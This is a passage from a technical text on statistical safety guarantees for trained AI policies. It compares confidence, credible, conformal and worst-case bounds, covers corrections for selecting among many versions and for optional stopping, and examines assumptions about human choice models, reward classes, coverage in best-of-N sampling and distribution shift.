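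The same question arises less visibly with language models, because developers often fit one reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. If 60% of annotators strongly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of about 0.4. It would fit the same difference if all the annotators shared the same faint preference. A small policy loss under the pooled reward could therefore be a small loss for everyone or a large loss for 40% of them. If the groups are known, a guarantee can bound the metric separately for each group's reward function, which shows the trade-off between groups.

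## Choosing the form of the probability bound

Suppose a developer chooses average cost as the metric for a chatbot and measures a sample average of 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 4,000 responses held out from training. The true average μ, over all the responses the chatbot would give, is unknown, and the guarantee has to bound μ or a related quantity. The common forms of bound differ in what their probability is taken over.

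| Form | Statement | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence bound | $\Pr(\mu\le U(D))\ge 1-\delta$ | the data set D, with μ fixed |
| Credible bound | $\Pr(\mu\le u\mid D)\ge 1-\delta$ | μ, with the data set fixed |
| Probably approximately correct (PAC) bound | $\Pr(\text{loss}\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$ once D reaches a stated size | the data set |
| Conformal bound | $\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\tau$ | the data set and the next case together |
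| Worst-case bound | $\mu\le u$ for every case in a stated set | nothing |

### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

A confidence bound describes how often the procedure that produced it is right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) warns of a mistake he often met when presenting his work. A researcher computes 0.8 as a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's return, then tells an executive that the return is at least 0.8 with probability 95%. Once the data are collected, neither the true return nor the 0.8 is random, so the return either is at least 0.8 or is not. The researcher can only say that 0.8 came from a procedure whose lower bounds are true for at least 95% of the data sets it might receive.

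The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 policies, each on its own fresh data, and 990 of them are unacceptable. If the test passes an unacceptable policy 5% of the time and always passes an acceptable one, about 50 unacceptable policies and 10 acceptable ones will pass. About 83% of the policies that pass are therefore unacceptable, even though each test had a failure probability of 5%.

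Calculating the probability that this particular policy is acceptable requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of μ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with a likelihood, a model of how probable the data would be for each value of μ, to give a posterior. A 95% credible upper bound is the value that μ is below with 95% posterior probability. Brown and colleagues' bound on return is a credible bound in which the uncertainty is over reward functions. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

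A 95% credible bound is right 95% of the time, on average, if the true value is drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood. If the prior or the likelihood is wrong, the error rate can be far higher than 5%. For example, suppose 5% of a chatbot's responses are harmful. A developer samples 100 responses and computes a 95% credible upper bound on the harmful share. The bound is wrong if it is below 5%.

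| Prior | How the responses really arise | How often the bound is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shares equally likely | 100 independent responses | 3.7% |
| Average of 1%, as strong as having already seen 98 harmless responses | 100 independent responses | 44% |
| All shares equally likely | 20 conversations of five responses, each wholly harmful or wholly harmless | 36% |

In the second row, the optimistic prior pulls the bound below 5% whenever the sample contains four or fewer harmful responses, which happens 44% of the time. In the third row, the prior causes no problem, but the likelihood is wrong because the developer treated five responses from one conversation as five independent observations. A confidence bound that assumed independence would fail in the same way.

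More data would eventually correct the optimistic prior but not the likelihood. Even with unlimited conversations, the credible bound in the third row would be wrong about 23% of the time, because its distance from the sample average would always be too small by a factor of √5. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) shows that credible sets based on a wrong likelihood do not in general contain the best-fitting parameter as often as their level suggests. Coverage can be worse when the unknown is a whole function. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) studies a prior that allows only step functions and shows that if the true function slopes, the credible set can end up almost never containing it.

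A further difficulty in reward inference is that some data are irrelevant to the question. The diner who always picked the muffin gave no evidence about cake and soup, so the posterior keeps whatever the prior assumed about them, however many lunches the robot watches. The reader of a credible bound should therefore check how much it changes under a different reasonable prior.

### Bounds fixed in advance, on average, and in the worst case

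A PAC bound has an accuracy ε as well as a failure probability δ, and it gives an amount of data that will be enough before any are collected. The "δ-ε-PAA" policies of Berdoz and Wattenhofer follow this pattern. A developer can therefore plan ahead, but the amount must suffice for the hardest problem the theorem covers, while a confidence bound can benefit from data that turn out to be favourable. Thomas discusses conservative policy iteration, an algorithm by Kakade and Langford that is guaranteed to improve a policy with high probability if the policy is far enough from optimal. On a small gridworld, it needed more data to make one improvement than Thomas's own methods needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. Thomas adds that this comparison is unfair to the algorithm, since Kakade and Langford wanted to show how the data requirement grows and probably didn't intend it to be run with those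 amounts. His own methods need less data but aren't guaranteed to find an improvement.

Conformal risk control drops δ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a trained system that has one adjustable setting λ, where higher values are more cautious. For a chatbot, λ could be the strictness of a filter, and the loss L_i(λ) could be the cost of whatever the filter lets through on prompt i. The developer takes n calibration prompts and picks the least strict setting that satisfies

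$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\tau$$

where B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most τ.

The proof starts from the least strict setting whose average loss over the n calibration prompts and the next prompt together is at most τ. If all the prompts come from the same source, the next one is equally likely to be any of these n + 1 prompts, so its expected loss at that setting is at most τ. The developer doesn't know the next prompt's loss and so uses the worst value, B. This can only make the chosen setting stricter, and a stricter setting never increases the loss.

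The sample average needs to be only slightly below τ. With 4,000 prompts, B = 1 and τ = 0.02, a setting qualifies if its sample average is at most 0.01976. Hoeffding's bound with δ = 5% would require a sample average below about 0.0006 for the same τ.

The statement is also weaker, since it averages over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a system that lists the objects in a photograph and should miss at most 10% of them on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 4,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.96% with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. If the rates were spread symmetrically around their average, nearly half of the splits missed more than 10%, though some of this spread comes from measuring each split on only 1,000 images. A developer calibrates once and then serves millions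 of prompts with the same setting, so an unlucky calibration affects all of them. With a large calibration set, any excess over the target is usually small. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calculates that a method targeting 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration points will typically achieve between 88% and 92%.

The requirement that caution never increases the loss matters more. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Most choices between trained policies don't meet this requirement, because a policy with more safety training may do worse on some prompts. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the requirement with stability, meaning that the average loss barely changes when one data point is added or removed. The guarantee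 loosens as the selection becomes less stable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that choosing among m settings can push the expected loss above τ by order √(log m / n). Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, extend the approach to choosing how far a new policy may depart from a safe one.

A worst-case bound involves no probability, so it doesn't depend on how the data were sampled. But without sampling assumptions, data support only a very weak bound. If the chatbot will face a million prompts and the developer has tested 4,000 of them, with a total loss of 80, the other 996,000 could each have a loss of 1, so the worst-case average loss is 0.996. A useful worst-case bound requires knowledge of how the system works, as in the proof about seL4, or a restriction to plausible cases. If the plausible cases form a 95% confidence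 set, the result is again a confidence bound, with δ = 5%.

### Hoeffding's bound and Student's t bound

For a test on held-out data, the natural choice is a confidence bound, since the developer controls the sampling and needs no prior. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the costs are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Write c̄ for the sample average. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

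$$\Pr(\mu-\bar c\ge t)\le e^{-st}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(\mu-\bar c)}\big]$$

Because the costs are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each response. A cost confined to an interval of length 1 can vary only so much, and this limits each factor to at most exp(s²/8n²). The right-hand side is then at most exp(−st + s²/8n). This is smallest at s = 4nt, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ:

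$$\mu\le\bar c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the chatbot, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, so the margin is 0.019 and the upper bound is 0.039, almost twice the sample average.

The bound is loose because it allows for the most variable costs possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation in this sample, s_c, is only 0.10, as it would be if about 4% of the responses cost 0.52 and the rest cost nothing. Student's t bound uses this information:

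$$\mu\le\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt n}$$

The fraction is the standard error, an estimate of how far the sample average typically falls from μ. The multiplier t is the 1−δ quantile of Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating the standard deviation. It is 1.83 for ten responses and 1.645 for 4,000. With 4,000 responses, the margin is 0.0026 and the upper bound is 0.023.

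This bound relies on the sample average being approximately normal over repeated samples. By the central limit theorem, this holds if n is large enough, but how large n must be depends on the costs. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of models with many different accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider such intervals appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

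Even thousands of responses may be too few for the t bound when harm is rare. Suppose one response in 4,000 has a harm score of 1 and the rest score 0. A sample of 4,000 then has a 37% chance of containing no harmful response. In that case the sample standard deviation is 0, so the t bound is also 0, which is below the true mean of 0.00025. Hoeffding's bound would be 0.019, which is above it. For harms that either happen or don't, exact binomial bounds avoid the problem.

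The reliability of the t bound also depends on the direction of the skew. Thomas drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail and computed lower bounds on its average. In small samples, the t bound was wrong less often than the permitted 5%. An upper bound on such data is wrong more often than permitted, because samples that miss the tail have both a low average and a low standard deviation. Thomas's result is therefore not evidence that the t bound is cautious in general. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the average harm cost, and harm costs usually have a long upper tail.

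There is a good compromise when the costs have known limits. Thomas describes the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the sample standard deviation but doesn't assume normality:

$$\mu\le\bar c+s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

| Bound | Upper bound on μ | Needs, besides independent responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | costs between 0 and 1 |
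| Empirical Bernstein | 0.026 | costs between 0 and 1 |
| Student's t | 0.023 | an approximately normal sample average |

In this example, dropping the assumption of normality widens the margin by only 0.003, which seems well worth accepting. A learned cost model makes the choice harder, because its scores usually have no fixed limits. Chittepu and colleagues use the t bound in their main method, with δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out data points, and give Hoeffding's bound as an alternative for scores with limits. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so if scores could run from −20 to 20, the margin with the same δ and sample size would be 0.68. A developer could cap the scores at a lower value, but the guarantee would then cover only the capped cost.

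### Choosing the best of many policies

These bounds assume the developer settled on one policy before looking at the test data. In practice, developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best, which favours versions that were lucky in the test. Suppose 100 versions all have a true average cost of 0.025 and their test errors are independent. Each version's t bound has a 5% chance of falling below 0.025, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest bound will therefore almost certainly publish a bound below the true cost.

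The union bound provides a simple correction. The chance that at least one of m bounds is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each bound has a failure probability of δ/m, all m hold together with probability at least 1−δ. The developer can then pick any version. For Hoeffding's bound,

$$\mu\le\bar c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 versions, the upper bound for a version that scored 0.020 rises from 0.039 to 0.051. The bound depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm, so a million versions would raise it to 0.066. The t bound rises from 0.023 to 0.025, but it now depends on the sample average being close to normal at the one-in-2,000 level, where the approximation is least reliable.

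The count m must include the versions the developer tested and discarded. The correction also requires the list of candidates to be fixed before anyone sees the test data. If a developer looks at the failures, uses them to retrain and tests again on the same responses, the new version depends on the test data and the correction no longer covers it.

Data splitting avoids the correction. The developer chooses a version using one part of the data and computes the bound for that version alone on the rest. Thomas puts a fifth of the data in the first part. With 800 responses for choosing and 3,200 for testing, a sample average of 0.020 on the larger part gives a Hoeffding bound of 0.042, lower than the 0.051 from the union bound. However, the choice is less reliable with only 800 responses, and the developer can use the test part only once. If the chosen version fails and the developer tries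 another on the same 3,200 responses, the bound must again include a correction for multiple candidates.

When some candidates are clearly more promising than others, testing them in a fixed order avoids the need to correct for multiple tests. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives methods for finding settings whose average loss is at most τ, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data. One method is to order the candidates before seeing these data, test each in turn at the full δ, and stop at the first that fails. For a filter, the order could run from the strictest setting to the loosest. Each test can use the full δ because the method can accept a candidate whose average loss exceeds τ only if the first such candidate in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ.

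Another option uses the similarity between candidates. Versions of one chatbot tend to fail on the same prompts, so 100 bounds don't have 100 independent chances to be wrong. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how the errors of different policies move together and compute lower bounds on welfare that hold for all the policies at once. They then choose the policy with the highest lower bound, which may not have the highest estimate, since a slightly lower estimate can be much more precise. When they apply this to dividing public money among social programmes, the method often spreads the budget over several programmes if the one with the highest estimate is uncertain.

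### Testing until the result looks good

A similar problem arises when a developer tests one policy, checks the bound as results come in, and stops once it falls below τ. Each check is another chance to get a false bound by luck. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval holds only when the number of questions is fixed in advance, and may fail when the results determine when to stop. Credible bounds aren't automatically safe either. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, discusses the popular claim that it doesn't matter when one stops if one uses Bayes factors, the Bayesian measure of evidence for one hypothesis over another. It reports that the claim is true only under specific conditions on the prior and hypotheses.

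If the developer plans a few looks, the union bound is enough. Four looks, after each thousand responses, would each use a failure probability of δ/4, and the Hoeffding bound at the last one would be 0.043 instead of 0.039. To allow a look after every response, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spends δ over time, giving the nth look a failure probability of

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

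The failure probabilities allotted to each look add up to δ over infinitely many looks. The resulting bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning that they hold at every sample size at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer may stop at any time for any reason. At 4,000 responses, a one-sided version gives 0.070. A tighter inequality, stated in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020), gives 0.058.

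Many recent confidence sequences come from an argument about betting. For each possible value of μ, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and bets, response by response, that this value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair or worse than fair for the gambler. The chance of ever reaching 20 coins in such a game is at most 1 in 20, so we can rule out, at δ = 0.05, any value against which the gambler reaches 20 coins. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops bounds of this kind. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, most of them adapt to the actual variance of the data.

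Hsu and Shekhar apply such methods to a language model's score on a fixed benchmark, using earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask next. On some of their synthetic data sets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than more elaborate rules. A developer therefore loses little by starting with random sampling, which is also easier to explain to an auditor.

### One side, and how small to make δ

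A safety guarantee usually needs only one side of an interval. An average cost below the estimate harms nobody, so all of δ can be assigned to the possibility that the cost is higher. A two-sided 95% interval assigns 2.5% to each side, so its upper end is a 97.5% upper bound. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.041 for that upper end, compared with 0.039 for the one-sided 95% bound. Developers should choose the side before seeing the data, using an upper bound for a cost or a loss and a lower bound for a return or an improvement.

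To bound an improvement over a baseline, it helps to run both policies on the same prompts and bound the average per-prompt difference in score. This removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder for both policies. But the differences can range from −1 to 1, which doubles Hoeffding's margin, so a bound that uses the sample standard deviation is usually better.

The usual δ of 0.05 is a convention, and Thomas leaves the choice to the user, who knows how much risk is acceptable in the application. The user can start from the harm of a false pass. If releasing an unacceptable policy would cost $50 million, and the developer will accept an expected loss of $100,000 per release from such mistakes, δ should be at most 0.002. The number of releases also matters. A company that tests 50 releases a year independently at δ = 0.05 has up to a 92% chance of at least one false pass.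 To keep the yearly chance below 5%, it needs a δ of about 0.001 for each release.

Making δ much smaller raises the upper bound only modestly. With Hoeffding's bound and 4,000 responses, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.002 raises the upper bound from 0.039 to 0.048, and reducing it to one in a million raises the bound to 0.062. But δ doesn't include the chance that the assumptions are false, so once δ is small, developers gain more from checking that users' prompts resemble the test prompts than from reducing it further.

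### Recognising a vacuous bound

A bound is vacuous if it would be true whatever the policy did. When costs lie between 0 and 1, an upper bound of 1.3 on the average is vacuous, and so is a bound of 250 on a policy loss that can't exceed 200. A guarantee should state the range of its metric so that readers can spot vacuous bounds. Some bounds that aren't vacuous are no more useful. For example, a normalised loss of at most 100% against a random policy means only that the robot is no worse than one that acts at random.

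It is also worth calculating the bound for a flawless result before collecting any data, because if that bound is above the tolerance τ, no policy can pass the test. If all 4,000 responses have zero loss, Hoeffding's bound is still 0.019. With τ = 0.01, even a perfect policy would need about 15,000 responses to pass. The empirical Bernstein bound can go as low as 0.002 with the same 4,000 responses. For conformal risk control, the minimum is B/(n+1), so with B = 1 and τ = 0.01 it needs at least 99 calibration prompts.

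## Writing down the assumptions and testing them

Every bound in the previous section depends on assumptions, and these are worth writing down only in a form that could turn out to be false. "The test data are representative" is too vague, because nobody could say what would count as evidence against it. A reader knows what to check if the assumption is instead "Users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which the developer drew at random from May's traffic."

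Most alignment guarantees depend on several of the following: a model of how human judgements relate to R*, a class of reward functions that contains R*, data that cover the policy's behaviour, deployment conditions that resemble those in the data, independent samples, and correct figures for how the world or an earlier policy behaves.

### How human judgements relate to R*

For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people choose. For demonstrations, the usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing an action more often the more valuable it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why we can't drop such assumptions and learn how a person chooses from the data alone, though that would be better.

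A person can be described by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, suppose the observer knows the environment and the whole policy exactly, so more observation can't help.

Any reward function R then fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. An owner who puts every plate on the right shelf may want the plates there and be good at achieving it, or may want them on the floor and be consistently wrong about how to get them there.

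This ignorance can be costly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever policy π′ the robot adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible:

$$\max_{R}\,\big[V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi'}\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'',R}\,\big[V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi''}\big]$$

The observed behaviour doesn't exclude that reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are very short. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows π. In another, each action that π prescribes earns a reward of 1, and the person greedily collects it. In the third, each of those actions earns −1, and the person always picks the worst option.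 Each program consists of a description of π and a few extra lines. Every explanation has to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter.

Simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite either. If we replace the reward R with −R, and the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward before acting on it, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer.

The final step is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it without a proof. They claim that any explanation we would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it must record the strength of every human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one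 the right explanation could have the shortest program. But the sign reversal alone shows that we can't rely on simplicity to pick out the right explanation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that someone has to add a normative assumption, a premise about what people value or how they err that can't be learned from their behaviour. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid this, because answering a question is also behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model rules out a sign reversal, in which people tend to choose what they value less, only by assuming that they choose the better response more often.

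### How wrong the human model can be

Since every such model is somewhat wrong, it matters how much its errors distort the inferred reward. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is noisily rational did much more damage than the type of irrationality did when the learner knew about it. For example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes longer planning concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. Being wrong about which options a person had can do more harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who buys the flashier of two packages because they couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes they could have will learn that they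 value flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. An annotator who has no time to read the longer of two answers creates the same problem.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. For any task with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed human model, they construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the maximum. This demonstrator has narrow spikes of probability at exactly the actions in the data, which is hardly realistic. The encouraging result excludes such spikes by assuming that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ, with a constant c > 0.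 Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where θ̃ is the inferred value and θ* the true one. Halving the human model's error halves this limit on the reward's error. The result also assumes that perfect knowledge of the person's planning would identify the reward uniquely. In gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward, including when the bias came from real people's play.

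Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure reward error with the STARC distance. They prove that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an almost maximal error in the inferred reward. For example, the STARC distance between 0.001R* and −0.001R* is the maximum possible, although people with those rewards would behave almost identically, being nearly indifferent. Under the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use, the two rewards are close. The STARC distance is more relevant to a guarantee about normalised loss, because normalising makes weak preferences count as much as strong ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on nearly indifferent people, so a guarantee could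 assume a minimum strength of preference.

### Checking the human model, or assuming less

A developer can first check the model against people's choices. Among held-out pairs where the fitted model gives one response a 73% chance, people should choose that response about 73% of the time. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) provides a formal test. The test fits the model to one part of the data, measures the misfit on the rest, and compares it with the misfit on data simulated from the model. Makur and Singh applied it to the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The misfit exceeded the 95% threshold in about 10% of random splits of the data when there were few chatbots, and in about 60% when there were 21. Some of this increase may be because the test can detect smaller misfits when there are more chatbots and more votes.

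A good fit shows that the model predicts annotators' choices, but those choices may not reflect value. If annotators always favour confident answers, a Bradley–Terry model that rewards confidence could fit their choices perfectly. To detect this, the developer needs cases where R* is known from another source, such as questions with verified answers or a game whose score the participants were told to maximise. The developer also needs to check the demonstrator's assumed skill, because it can change a bound a lot.

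Another approach assumes less about the link function, the formula that turns a difference in return into a probability of choice. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) requires only that this function is smooth, increases with the difference in return, and treats both sides symmetrically. In each round, the algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters. It then generates N pairs of batches, each with D runs of the old policy in one batch and D runs of the changed policy in the other, and asks a judge which batch in each pair is better. If the changed policy wins most of the votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The algorithm uses only the sign of the difference, so it doesn't need the exact formula.

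Zhang and Ying prove that the expected size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change could still improve the return, shrinks at the rate

$$\sqrt d\;\cdot\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of rounds and σ′(0) the slope of the link function at zero. If two policies' returns differ by less than ε_D, the judge may be unable to identify the better one. ε_D is roughly proportional to H/√D. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many pairs. For a network with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. The gradient can also be small at a poor policy that no small change improves, so the theorem gives no bound on return. The experiments used simulated judges.

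The method still assumes that judges tend to favour the higher return, and even then they can choose the policy with the lower average when they compare single runs. Suppose one policy always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 except in one run in a thousand, when a disaster brings the return down to −199. The second policy's average is only 0.8, but a Bradley–Terry judge would choose it in 52% of comparisons, so it would win a majority vote with enough judges. Comparing very large batches of runs would solve this, but Zhang and Ying note that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately.

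### A reward class that contains R*

Inference can only find a reward function in the class that the developer allows. For the kitchen robot, that class is the weighted sums of twelve features. If the owner also hates noise late in the evening and no feature measures noise, every weighting may be wrong, however many demonstrations the robot receives. A developer can check for missing features by adding some and testing whether the larger model predicts held-out choices better.

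Some preferences don't fit any single reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they judge each pair on a different attribute. It also reports that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to identify the mix of preferences in a group. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But the acceptable compromise is B in the first group and A in the second. Identifying the mix requires people to rank three or more responses at once.

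When annotators differ, the fitted reward depends on how the developer combines their judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about pooled comparisons in general. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average share of wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If all pairs are equally common in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B comes first even though a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C in the data, A comes first. A guarantee that refers to "the users' R*" should therefore state whose judgements the developer pooled and which responses they compared.

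Part of this assumption can be tested statistically. Bradley–Terry implies weak stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data refute it, so passing one may only mean that there were too few data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes the failure of transitivity as the null hypothesis, which the data have to refute.

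The test measures how much better the data fit the observed win rates than they fit the most favourable intransitive explanation. For n comparisons of each pair, each pair's contribution is

$$2n\,\big[\hat p\ln(2\hat p)+(1-\hat p)\ln(2-2\hat p)\big]$$

where p̂ is the observed win rate. To turn A > B > C into a cycle, one must reverse either the result for A against C or the results for both other pairs. The statistic is the smaller of these two costs, minimised over all sets of three responses. If it exceeds 4.23, the developer can accept transitivity with a failure probability of about 5%, however many responses there are. When the higher-ranked response wins 60% of the time in every pair, this takes about 105 comparisons per pair. At 55%, it takes about 420. Ordinary preference data sets seldom repeat a comparison that often, so developers would have to collect these data specially. Passing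 would establish transitivity, though not the rest of the Bradley–Terry model.

The same reversal is useful for other assumptions. A developer can start from the null hypothesis that test prompts and users' prompts differ by more than a stated amount on some measure, and try to reject it, rather than look for a difference and find none.

### Coverage

A learned reward model is accurate only where it has data, while the guarantee concerns responses that the final policy gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the gap for best-of-N sampling from a starting policy π₀, with a learned reward model R̂ choosing among the N responses. They measure the reward model's error on the starting policy's own responses, and a policy's coverage by how much more likely it makes its typical responses than π₀ does:

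$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat R-R^*)^2\big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If π always gives one particular response, and π₀ gives it 1% of the time, then C(π) is 100. Lower values mean better coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat R-R^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses could therefore be as high as 0.1, ten times ε. Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N and the reward model's average error is at most √(Nε²).

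This error appears in Huang and colleagues' bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a large enough N, the loss compared with a rival policy π is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C(\pi)\ln(1/\varepsilon^2)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the rival's. The second term rises because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates.

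Suppose R̂ is correct except for one response that occurs once in 10,000 draws. Its true reward is 0, but R̂ scores it 1, and no other response scores above 0.9. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is among the N draws, which happens about 0.1% of the time with N = 10, 9.5% with N = 1,000, and more than 99.99% with N = 100,000. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that for any large enough N, there are cases where the loss is of order √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors.

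Whether a well-chosen N is optimal depends on the coverage condition. No method can guarantee a loss below about √(Cε²)/4, where C is the average of the ratio π/π₀. If the ratio never exceeds some number C_∞, setting N to about C_∞ ln(1/ε) gives a loss of order √(C_∞ε² ln(1/ε)), which is close to the best possible rate in ε. If only the average C is small, even the best N cannot guarantee a loss below order ε^{2/3}. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, that loss is about 0.02, compared with 0.003 at the √(Cε²) rate.

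Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N weights responses in proportion to how far their score exceeds a threshold, which limits how much more likely any response can become. It achieves the optimal rate, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. In a test on school mathematics problems with N = 8,192 and a weak reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, and the alternative raised it by 0.9% at its best setting. With the strongest reward model, both raised accuracy by 12–13%.

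A developer can estimate C from the two policies' probabilities, but a sample may miss the rare responses with the largest ratios. The best check is to have people rate responses from the final policy.

### Stationarity

A sampling bound applies to the distribution that the test prompts came from. If users' prompts come from another distribution, the bound must be adjusted for the difference between the two. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If this distance is at most 0.02, the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 0.02, so an upper bound of 0.039 becomes 0.059.

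A pass-or-fail verdict can be more sensitive than an average to small changes in the distribution of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves that an arbitrarily small change in this distribution can destroy a property defined by performance thresholds, because performance may drop sharply on a "cliff set" of tasks. Similarly, a policy that only just met the tolerance τ may exceed it after a tiny change in the distribution.

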